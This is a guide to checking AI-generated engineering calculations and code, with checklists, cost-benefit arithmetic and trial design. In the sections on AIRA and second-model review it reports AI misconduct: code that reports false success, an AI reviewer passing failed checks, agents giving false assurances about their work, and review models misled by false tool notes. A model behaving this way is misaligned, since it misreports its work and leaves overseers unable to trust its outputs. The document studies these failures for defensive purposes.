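The software can point out some weaknesses itself instead of asking the engineer to find them. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *It makes you think* with 24 people who used an AI to draw up shortlists, a task similar to choosing which job applicants to interview. The AI suggested factors for ranking the candidates. In half of the design, each suggestion came with a critique of up to two sentences describing its risks, limits or biases; the other half had no critiques.

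Drosos and colleagues concluded that the critiques can make people think more critically about the suggestions and their own reasoning. People's experience of the critiques depended partly on the task's urgency and importance, their own knowledge, and whether they could act on the critique. Shortlisting has no single right answer, so the study can't show whether critiques reduce the share of wrong outputs that people accept. The critiques also come from an AI and may be wrong. A warning that the beam formula assumes a spread load would help Ines by giving her something to check, unlike a general warning that calculations can contain errors.

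Ashktorab and colleagues tested forcing functions on written answers and found no significant benefit. Thirty-four employees of a large company answered eight staff questions about subjects such as leave and travel, using a reference document and an AI's suggested answers. Four of the suggestions were hallucinations, plausible answers that the document didn't support. On half of the tasks, each person had one of three forcing functions: writing their own answer before seeing the AI's, reading the document first, or seeing coloured highlights on the passages most similar to the suggestion.

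Hallucinated suggestions lowered the average quality of the final answers from 5.77 to 4.34 on a scale based on six yes-or-no questions. The forcing functions did not significantly reduce this drop, together or separately. The paper's introduction claims that they improved quality overall, but that effect was not significant either (p = 0.079).

The experiment was a weak test of the forcing functions. People used some of the AI's text in about 92% of their answers when the suggestion was sound and in only 13% when it was a hallucination. They were already rejecting most of the bad suggestions, perhaps because the document was on the screen and the instructions told them to check it. With about 11 people per forcing function, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate improvement. One of the functions was also poorly made, since a participant complained that it nearly always highlighted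 the wrong part of the document.

In the written answers, some people kept the AI's wrong text and added the correct information to it, a problem that a count of accepted and rejected outputs would miss. One answer told an employee that they could of course use the corporate credit card for a private hotel stay, and then told them to book with their personal card. Tomas could make the same mistake by leaving the assistant's stopping time in a requirement and adding the correct one from the standard. The requirement would then contradict itself.

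Writing an answer before seeing the AI's didn't always protect people from a bad suggestion. One participant sensibly wrote that they didn't have the information, but replaced that answer with a reworded version of the AI's hallucination after seeing it. A forcing function may therefore need a further question, such as what evidence changed the user's mind.

Ashktorab and colleagues also suspect that forcing functions can make people rely more on the AI in tasks that don't have them. In those tasks, people who had to write their own answers first in other tasks used the AI's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% for people who had highlights in other tasks. The first group may have been making up for the extra effort, but the difference between the groups was not quite significant. If the effect is real, forcing Ines to estimate every beam stress might lead her to check the gearbox calculations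 less.

The researchers recommend using forcing functions only when the AI isn't highly confident. An assistant's stated confidence is often a poor guide to its accuracy, so the hoist team could use its own records instead. Most of the errors in those records are in beams with a central load. A two-minute estimate that reliably catches the error is well worth the time for these beams, but not for the rest, where accepting a result unchecked wastes less than two minutes on average.

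### Fifteen checks for code that hides its failures

Suppose Ruth's assistant writes a function that reports to the hoist's controller whether the brake has engaged. If the brake sensor doesn't respond, the function logs a warning but still reports that the brake is engaged. The code passes every test because the sensor works in all of them. The first time the sensor fails in use, the controller will act on a false report.

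*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) proposes a 15-item checklist for this kind of fault, in which code keeps running and appears to succeed after something has gone wrong. The table lists seven of the checks as questions Ruth could ask.

| AIRA check | Question for Ruth |
|---|---|
| Success integrity | Can the code report success after a critical step has failed? |
| Broad exception suppression | Does it catch errors and carry on as if nothing had happened? |
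| Ambiguous return contracts | Could an empty result mean either "nothing found" or "the search failed"? |
| Startup integrity | Can the program start normally after part of its setup has failed? |
| Confidence misrepresentation | Does it present a degraded result without saying how reliable it is? |
| Test coverage asymmetry | Do the tests cover failures as thoroughly as normal use? |
| Retry drift | Could a second attempt repeat an action that already happened? |

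A program runs 13 of the checks by scanning the code by fixed rules, and the other two need a person. Each check ends in a pass, a fail or "unknown", and Parris advises treating "unknown" as a fail in critical code until somebody investigates. An ordinary checklist could use this rule too, because an engineer who can't answer a question might otherwise tick the box.

Parris hypothesizes that AI-written code may need such checks because of how coding models are trained. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their output, and a program that crashes probably gets a worse rating than one that returns a wrong result. Training could therefore reward code that fails silently. He hasn't tested this directly, which would require comparing models before and after that kind of training.

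He tested whether the patterns are more common in AI-written code. He ran his scanner on 955 files from code changes attributed to AI agents and 955 files attributed to people, matched by programming language and file size. The table gives the average number of high-severity findings per file.

| Language | AI-attributed | Human |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 0.682 | 0.367 |
| Python | 0.293 | 0.129 |
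| TypeScript | 0.319 | 0.224 |
| All files | 0.435 | 0.242 |

The largest gap was in error handling, with 263 failed checks in the AI-attributed files and 185 in the human ones. The human files failed more checks on background tasks that run without supervision (96 against 80), so the scanner didn't flag AI-attributed code more often in every category.

Some of the suspicious patterns counted in these figures may be harmless or deliberate. Parris acknowledges this and says a person should review every finding before changing the code. He also matched the files by language and size but not by purpose, so the AI agents may have worked on kinds of software where these patterns are more common. A few files can also distort an average. In his earlier pilot with 600 files, one file produced 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in the human-written TypeScript code.

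No engineers used the checklist in these tests. The results suggest Ruth has good reason to check how AI-written code handles failures, but they don't show that AIRA would make her accept fewer bad changes or stop her from rejecting good ones. Its false alarms could even lead her to ignore it. The studies in surgery, aviation and office work don't provide the missing evidence, because none tested a checklist on AI-written code or engineering calculations.

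AIRA would also miss many errors. If the assistant sets the hoist's maximum lowering speed to 0.5 m/s instead of 0.3 m/s, the program may report every failure correctly and still lower the load too fast. Parris says that a pass doesn't mean the system is safe. Ruth would need other checks for wrong numbers and misread requirements.

Ruth shouldn't treat an AI's checklist answers as a substitute for her own. Parris had a language model fill in the checklist for three single files from a system that he had already scanned. The scanner had recorded 22 failed checks in these files, and the model passed 17 of them. He interprets this as the same tendency to hide failures, now in an AI reviewer. But nobody independently established which of the 22 were real faults, so the scanner may have been too strict. Either way, the model's answers depended heavily on something other than the fixed rules.

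### A note that travels with the answer

AIRA is for code, but engineers also copy AI-written text and figures into reports and design notes, where colleagues may take them for established facts. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, proposes on its online community, EngX, that a one-page "Decision Grade Answer Note" stay with an AI answer whenever someone reuses it. The note has six questions, and the AI answer remains a draft until all of them are resolved.

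For the hoist's main beam, an honest note might look like this.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the claim? | The largest bending stress in the main beam is 71 MPa |
| What is the exact source? | The assistant's calculation of 4 May, from load drawing revision C |
| Where does it apply? | To the 3 m beam with a 10 kN load, but not to the rest of the frame |
| What does it assume, and what would change the conclusion? | The load is spread evenly along the beam; a central load would double the stress |
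| If sources disagree, which one wins? | The load drawing |
| What check will someone run before reuse, and who owns it? | Ines will compare the assumed load with the drawing |

Anyone with the drawing could now find the mistake in a minute. Without the note, Tomas might see only "71 MPa" in a report and have no reason to doubt it. Even a stress that is right for this beam could be badly wrong for a longer one, and the note's third answer would warn a colleague who wanted to reuse it.

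The note's usefulness depends on who fills it in. If the assistant did, it might write "standard beam theory" under assumptions, which would sound reasonable and hide the error. It could also invent a source, a risk the IET mentions. If Ines filled it in, she would have to take the assumptions from the calculation itself and open the drawing.

The IET suggests starting with the questions about the source and the check, which it says matter most. For the beam, this would leave out the most useful question, because the source was genuine and the mistake was in an assumption. A team could instead choose its first questions based on the errors it has found in its own work.

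The IET's completed example shows how a check can miss an important assumption. An engineer wants to update two tests to meet a new requirement in a standard. The note assumes that the product's configuration matches a table in the standard, but the only check is to confirm the wording of section 5.3, a different part. If the configuration doesn't match the table, the engineer can carry out the check as planned and still update the tests wrongly.

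The IET says that naming an owner makes it more likely that somebody will do the check, but it reports no test of this or of the note as a whole. The flight-simulator experiments on accountability give this idea only mixed support. The IET also warns against letting the note become a ritual, and says that a check nobody will do is not a control. A concrete task helps here. If Ines's task is written as "compare the load with drawing revision C", Tomas can ask her what the drawing showed, whereas "review the calculation" would leave him with little to ask.

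## Writing a checklist for a team and testing whether it works

The hoist team can write a more useful checklist than any it could copy, because it can find out which mistakes its own assistant makes. The team starts with a record of past errors and finishes by testing the checklist. It repeats part of the test whenever the vendor changes the model.

### Logging errors by task

For each output they check, Ines, Tomas and Ruth write down the task, the model version, whether the output was right and, if not, what was wrong and how long the repair took. They have to log the correct outputs too, because they can't calculate an error rate from the mistakes alone. After some months, their log might look like this.

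| Task | Outputs | Wrong | Most common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beams with a central load | 40 | 8 | Load treated as evenly spread |
| Other beams | 160 | 2 | Mixed-up units |
| Requirement drafts | 50 | 10 | Number without a source |
| Variable renames | 300 | 3 | Name missed in one file |
| Other code changes | 200 | 70 | Failure reported as success |

The log leaves out errors that nobody noticed. To find some of them, the team could pick 20 accepted outputs at random each month and have someone redo them in full.

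Many teams would have no existing measurements to test a checklist against. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, of whom 325 finished. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 24% said their organisations tracked no measures of code review, and only 22% said they tracked defects that reached production.

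### When a check is worth its time

Let p be the chance that an output is wrong and L the hours lost if the error gets through. Without a check, the team loses p × L hours per output on average. A check takes c hours and finds a share d of the errors, so with it the team loses c + p × (1 − d) × L. The check pays if the second amount is smaller than the first, which means:

p × d × L > c

Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong, a check finds 60% of errors, and an error wastes 40 hours. Each check is then worth spending up to 0.05 × 0.6 × 40 = 1.2 hours on. If 1% of outputs are wrong, the limit falls to about 14 minutes. The table applies this rule to the team's log, again assuming the check finds 60% of errors.

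| Output | Chance of error | Loss from an error | Check is worth up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central-load beam, before ordering steel | 20% | 40 h | 4.8 h |
| Other beam, before ordering steel | 1.25% | 40 h | 18 min |
| Other beam, in an early sketch | 1.25% | 2 h | 54 s |
| Requirement with a stopping time | 20% | 60 h | 7.2 h |
| Variable rename | 1% | 10 min | 4 s |

These values are rough. Two errors in 160 beams are consistent with a true error rate from about 0.3% to 4.4%, so the 18 minutes could be anywhere from five minutes to an hour. A three-minute check is worth doing across that whole range, but a half-hour check may not be. The team knows even less about d until it has tested the check.

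A check can also lead an engineer to reject correct work. If it does this for a share f of correct outputs, and redoing each takes R hours, the check saves time only if p × d × L exceeds c + (1 − p) × f × R. With f at 5% and R at three hours, false rejections waste about nine minutes per output. A team should worry more about this loss as the assistant improves, because it matters little when a check saves 72 minutes but uses up most of the 14 minutes that a check saves at an error rate of 1%.

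The rule only works for losses that the team can sensibly express in hours. A beam that breaks could kill somebody, so the team should check every figure that safety depends on, and use the rule for those figures only to choose between checks.

### A short checklist for a strength calculation

The list below covers the mistakes in the team's beam log. The last column shows what Ines would write for the hoist's main beam.

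| Question | Evidence to write down | Main beam |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Where do the load and supports sit on the drawing? | Drawing revision and a small sketch | Revision C; 10 kN at mid-span, a support at each end |
| 2. What stress does a hand estimate give? | The working | 10 × 3 ÷ 4 = 7.5 kN·m; with 53 cm³, about 142 MPa |
| 3. For what load and supports does the assistant's formula hold? | The formula and a handbook page | Load × span ÷ 8, for an evenly spread load |
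| 4. Where do the section modulus and its units come from? | The supplier's table | 53 cm³, same in both calculations |
| 5. Do the two stresses agree within 10%, and are both below the limit? | Both stresses and the limit | 142 and 71 MPa against 120 MPa: reject |
| Signed | Name, date and model version | Ines, 4 May |

Ines answers questions 1 and 2 before she opens the assistant's calculation, so that its tidy layout can't influence her estimate. Question 5 sets a margin of 10% so that she doesn't have to decide how much disagreement to tolerate after she has seen both figures. A team could choose another margin, as long as it does so beforehand.

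For a beam this simple, answering the questions takes about three minutes and repeats most of the calculation. The list saves more time on the hoist's whole frame, which would take Ines two days to work out by hand. There she could answer the same questions for the two or three most heavily loaded members. She would have to choose them from the drawing herself, because an assistant that had misplaced a load might also name the wrong members.

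Tomas and Ruth need their own lists. A list for requirement drafts might include the question "Which clause or calculation does each number come from?", with the clause copied out as evidence. A list for controller code might include "What does the program report when the brake sensor is unplugged?", with the test output attached.

### Who signs

Each checklist needs one named signer, who should be able to judge the work. Engineers disagree about who that should be when AI agents are involved. LeadDev asked respondents about a case in which one AI agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Kerner reports that 48% would hold the person who requested the change accountable for how it behaves in production, while 14% would hold the person who approved it accountable.

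Professional codes for licensed engineers are stricter about signatures. The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the US has long barred engineers from signing documents on subjects in which they lack competence, or documents prepared outside their direction and control. Under the 2020 code of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), engineers may approve, sign or seal only work that they have prepared or reviewed, or that others have done under their responsible charge. Neither rule makes an exception for work from a computer program. On a plain reading, Ines could use the assistant's figure in a document she signs only if she has reviewed it herself and knows enough about beams to do so. Licensing boards set their own binding rules and the societies revise their codes, so a team should check the current wording before deciding what a signature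 on its checklist means.

In experiments, making people accountable reduced automation bias only some of the time, so a signature line can't replace the questions above it.

For outputs where an error would have serious consequences, the signer should be someone other than the person who gave the assistant the task. This is unusual in practice. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study by Raida and Hou of 25,264 pull requests (code changes proposed for review) by AI agents in open-source projects. In 78.9% of them, a single developer both reviewed the agent's code and made any corrections. Pull requests with one reviewer were merged about as often as those with several (81.2% and 80.3%), but the study had no data on later bugs, so it doesn't show that one reviewer is enough.

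### More changes than people can read

A three-minute checklist is manageable for an engineer who checks 20 beam stresses a day. Code review is harder because AI agents can produce changes faster than people can read them.

The most detailed figures come from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

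| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the number of pull requests per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. Not all of this increase was due to AI. The main estimate, which removes changes that affected everyone in the same month, is that AI use raised a developer's output to 1.46 times what it would have been.

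The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without commenting. Reviewers probably read many of the changes less closely, since they had twice as many to read and most were longer, though some of the approvals without comments may have followed careful reading.

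The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that this measure would not reveal all defects or maintenance problems. The company gave its developers unlimited access to AI tools, so other companies may see smaller changes.

Other studies find that review is the slow step. In a Harvard paper by Chen and Stratton, reported in TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, developers with AI wrote 30% more code, but the average review took 10.48 days instead of 7.03, and the amount of finished software did not rise significantly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects and found that someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use. The rate was typically about eight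 percentage points lower for those with traceable AI use. That gap vanished when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few people who submit many AI-written changes may account for it.

Companies have not settled on rules for this. In one LeadDev report, 57% of organisations required people to review all AI-generated code. In LeadDev's later survey on code review, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written. Only 14% said they had clear standards for reviewing AI code and applied them consistently. The agents' reviews often supplement human ones, since 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI code before merging it. But 68% said reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed a closer look. An error log and the checking rule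 can help reviewers decide.

### Checking an agent's work without reading all of it

Suppose an agent rewrites the hoist's controller software, changing 60 files, and Ruth has time to read ten. If three of the 60 contain a serious fault and she picks ten at random, she has a 43% chance of opening at least one of the three. If only one file is faulty, the chance of opening it is 17%.

A random sample is therefore a poor way to find one dangerous fault, though it is a good way to estimate how common faults are. Ruth would do better to read every file that affects the brake, the emergency stop or the lowering speed, and then a few of the others at random. Suppose there are six such files, and they are likely to contain half of the serious faults. If she finds 60% of the faults in any file she reads, reading those six gives a d of 0.3. Reading ten random files takes longer and gives a d of 0.1.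 With a 20% chance of a serious fault and a loss of 40 hours, reading the six files is worth up to 2.4 hours of her time, and reading the ten random ones up to 48 minutes.

The random files are still useful. If Ruth finds several faults in them, the agent's work is probably worse than she assumed, and she should send the whole change back instead of repairing only the faults she found.

Tests can cover the files Ruth doesn't read, as long as someone other than the agent decides what the right results are. Tomas could write down the expected speeds and stopping times from the requirements before the agent starts, and Ruth could keep the tests where the agent can't edit them. To measure how good the tests are, she could put 20 faults into a copy of the program, one at a time, and count how many make a test fail. If 12 do, the tests have a d of about 0.6 for faults of that kind.

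In *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026) propose that developers stop trying to inspect everything and instead review selected evidence that the result is reliable, such as the agent's main decisions, its assumptions and the links between requirements and code. They offer this as a vision and report no experiment. It matters who selects the evidence, because an agent that misread the lowering speed could pick only evidence that rests on the same mistake.

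Ruth can avoid this by choosing the evidence before the agent starts. She might require a list of every file the agent changed outside its task, a test for each safety requirement, with results showing that the test failed on the old code and passes on the new, and a recording from the test rig with the brake sensor unplugged. She can check each of these against something the agent did not write.

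Aleti and colleagues also suggest treating released code as provisional and having AI agents monitor it in use. This could suit a website, where a team can reverse a bad change in minutes. On a hoist, the first sign of a fault might be a falling load, so the team would have to monitor the code on a test rig.

Some developers working alone already read only the key parts of an agent's code. Osmani, a software engineer, warns in a post on code review that skipping review only postpones the work. Under the checking rule, a developer who skips review saves c now but may lose L later, which makes sense for a prototype but not for a brake controller.

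### Why a second model is not an independent check

A team short of reviewers will be tempted to have another AI model review the code. This helps less if the reviewing model makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code.

Suppose 30 of the 70 wrong code changes in the team's log contain slips, such as an unhandled error, and 40 come from misreading an ambiguous requirement in a way that both models share. If the reviewing model finds 80% of the slips but only 10% of the misreadings, it will find 24 + 4 = 28 of the 70, or 40%. A team that had tested it only on slips would expect it to find 56. Worse, 36 of the 42 wrong changes it misses are misreadings, and nothing looks wrong with them because the code, the review and probably the tests are all based on the same misreading.

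Shared mistakes are especially likely when the same model does both jobs, but a model from another company may share some too, because companies train their models on much of the same public text. To measure this, the team can take the 70 wrong changes from its log, remove the notes about what was wrong, mix in correct changes, and count how many errors of each type the reviewing model finds. The result will somewhat overstate how well the model catches errors, because the log contains only errors that somebody noticed.

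The checking rule also applies to a second check if d counts only errors that the first check would have missed. Suppose the error rate is 5%, the loss is 40 hours, Ruth finds 60% of errors and a model finds half of the rest. The model's review is then worth up to 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 40 = 0.4 hours per change. If the model finds only errors that Ruth would have found, its review is worth nothing as a second check, although it might save her time.

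Notes supplied with the code can also mislead a model that reviews it. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had eleven versions of AI models look for security flaws in C and C++ functions, some faulty and some already repaired. The models usually also received notes presented as the output of a program-analysis tool. When a note falsely claimed that a missing safety check was present, the share of real flaws that some models found was up to 19 percentage points lower than with true notes about the same operations. Notes that falsely claimed a check was missing did much less harm; the models tended to look for the check and find it.

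A coding agent's summary of its own work often contains such assurances, for example that the agent has handled all sensor failures. Liu and Gao didn't test these summaries, but a cautious team would hide them from the reviewing model. Telling the model to be sceptical did not reliably help in the experiments. A better method was to have the model verify each claim separately, then show it the refuted ones before it judged the function. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model, but the gain for another was smaller and not statistically significant.

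Giving the model a checklist may even make its judgments less accurate. In a pilot by Liu and Gao with 30 pairs of faulty and repaired functions, one model judged both functions correctly in ten pairs when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers presented facts about the code as a checklist, it did so in only five or six, because it declared more functions safe after going through the items. The pilot was small, but it is a reason to test any checklist written for people before giving it to a model.

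Some survey evidence also supports this, but it is easy to read too much into it. TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* reports on a survey by TestMu AI, a software-testing company. In the survey, 29% of teams that used a second model as a judge shipped code they didn't understand, compared with 15% of other teams. The second model may have made people careless, or teams with too much code to read may have been more likely to adopt one.

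### Testing the checklist with planted errors

To test whether the team's checklist works, an organiser can give engineers a set of outputs with known errors, randomly assign half of the engineers to use the checklist, and compare what the two groups accept. The organiser should count these decisions rather than ask the engineers whether the checklist made them feel more careful.

Each engineer might get 40 beam calculations, 30 correct and ten wrong. The wrong ones should resemble errors from the log and include some that no checklist question covers, and the person who chooses them should not have seen the checklist. Two engineers outside the trial should solve all 40 by hand, since an unnoticed error in a supposedly correct output would make a good reviewer look overcautious. Each participant accepts, rejects or corrects each output and gives a reason, since someone may reject a wrong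 stress value because of a fault that isn't there. The software records the time taken. No output from the trial should be used in a real design.

A quarter of these outputs are wrong, compared with 5% of the team's real beam calculations, and seeing errors so often may make people more alert than they would be at work. But at the real rate, each engineer would have to judge 200 outputs to see ten errors. At five minutes per output, that would take almost 17 hours, instead of just over three at the higher rate.

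The organiser also has to decide how many engineers to recruit. Suppose engineers without the list catch 40% of the errors, and the team wants to be able to detect a rise to 60%. With the usual standards, a two-sided significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size, the number of errors needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94.1

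The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Each group needs about 95 judgments of planted errors, if the judgments are independent.

The judgments won't be independent, because a careful engineer will tend to catch many of her ten errors and a hurried one will tend to catch few. If the correlation between one engineer's judgments is 0.1, the number of judgments needed has to be multiplied by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. Each group then needs about 180 judgments, or 18 engineers. Giving each engineer 20 errors would reduce that to 14 engineers per group, but the trial would need at least ten per group however many errors each engineer was given.

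Three people can't run this trial alone. They could join other teams that use the same assistant, or run a smaller pilot in which each person judges 20 errors without the list and later 20 different ones with it. The pilot could reveal confusing questions and show how long the list takes. It would be weak evidence that the list works, since any improvement might come from practice.

The trial has to measure both reliance rates to detect a checklist that only makes people reject more of the assistant's output. The table shows invented results for two checklists, with 18 engineers in each group.

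| | No list | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors rejected, of 180 | 72 (40%) | 108 (60%) | 108 (60%) |
| Correct outputs rejected, of 540 | 54 (10%) | 59 (11%) | 162 (30%) |

Both lists catch the same number of errors, but at work List A would save time and List B would waste it. In 1,000 ordinary outputs, 50 of them wrong, either list would catch ten more errors than before. That would save 400 hours, at 40 hours per error, while filling in the list would take 50 hours. With List A, engineers would also redo about ten more correct outputs, which would waste about 29 hours at three hours each. With List B, they would redo 190 more and waste 570 hours. Overall, List A would save about 320 hours and List B would lose about 220.

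Even a list with results between these two might work only by making people stricter. The team could test this with a third group that gets no questions, only a warning that some outputs are wrong and advice to reject anything doubtful. If this group caught as many errors as the checklist group and rejected no more correct outputs, the team could replace the list with one sentence giving the same warning and advice.

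The organiser should be careful with a result of "no significant difference" in rejected correct outputs. With 30 correct outputs per engineer and the same correlation of 0.1, this trial could reliably detect a rise from 10% to about 22% but could easily miss a rise to 15%, which would waste more than 140 hours in the example above. The team should look at the whole confidence interval and work out how many hours the worst plausible value would waste.

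The results also give the team a better estimate of d for its checking rule. If engineers catch 40% of errors without the list and 60% with it, d is 0.2, not 0.6. At a 5% error rate and a loss of 40 hours per missed error, the list justifies up to 24 minutes of checking per output rather than 72, which is still far more than a three-minute list takes.

### When the model changes

After a model update, the team should rerun its stored beam calculations on the new version and compare the errors with those in the log. It should not be quick to drop a question from the checklist just because the new version does well. If the new version gets all 40 central-load beams right, its true error rate on such beams could still be as high as about 7%. At that rate, a check that finds 60% of errors is still worth spending up to 1.7 hours on before the team orders steel. To be 95% confident that the error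 rate is below 1%, the team would need about 300 correct results in a row.

New kinds of error deserve a quicker response. If the updated assistant confuses two steel grades even once, that is enough reason to temporarily add a question about the grade, because the question takes only 20 seconds and is easy to remove later.

The team can also change the assistant's instructions. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers working with coding agents and found that they regularly updated reusable material as part of their supervision. Developers in online discussions also described turning guidance they kept repeating into something they could reuse. The hoist team could add a standing instruction that the assistant must list the load and supports before it calculates a stress. Ines could then answer question 3 with less searching. The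 instruction may also make the mistake rarer, but the team should keep the question until the log shows that it has. The team should also rerun the stored beams after changing the instructions, as it would after a model update.
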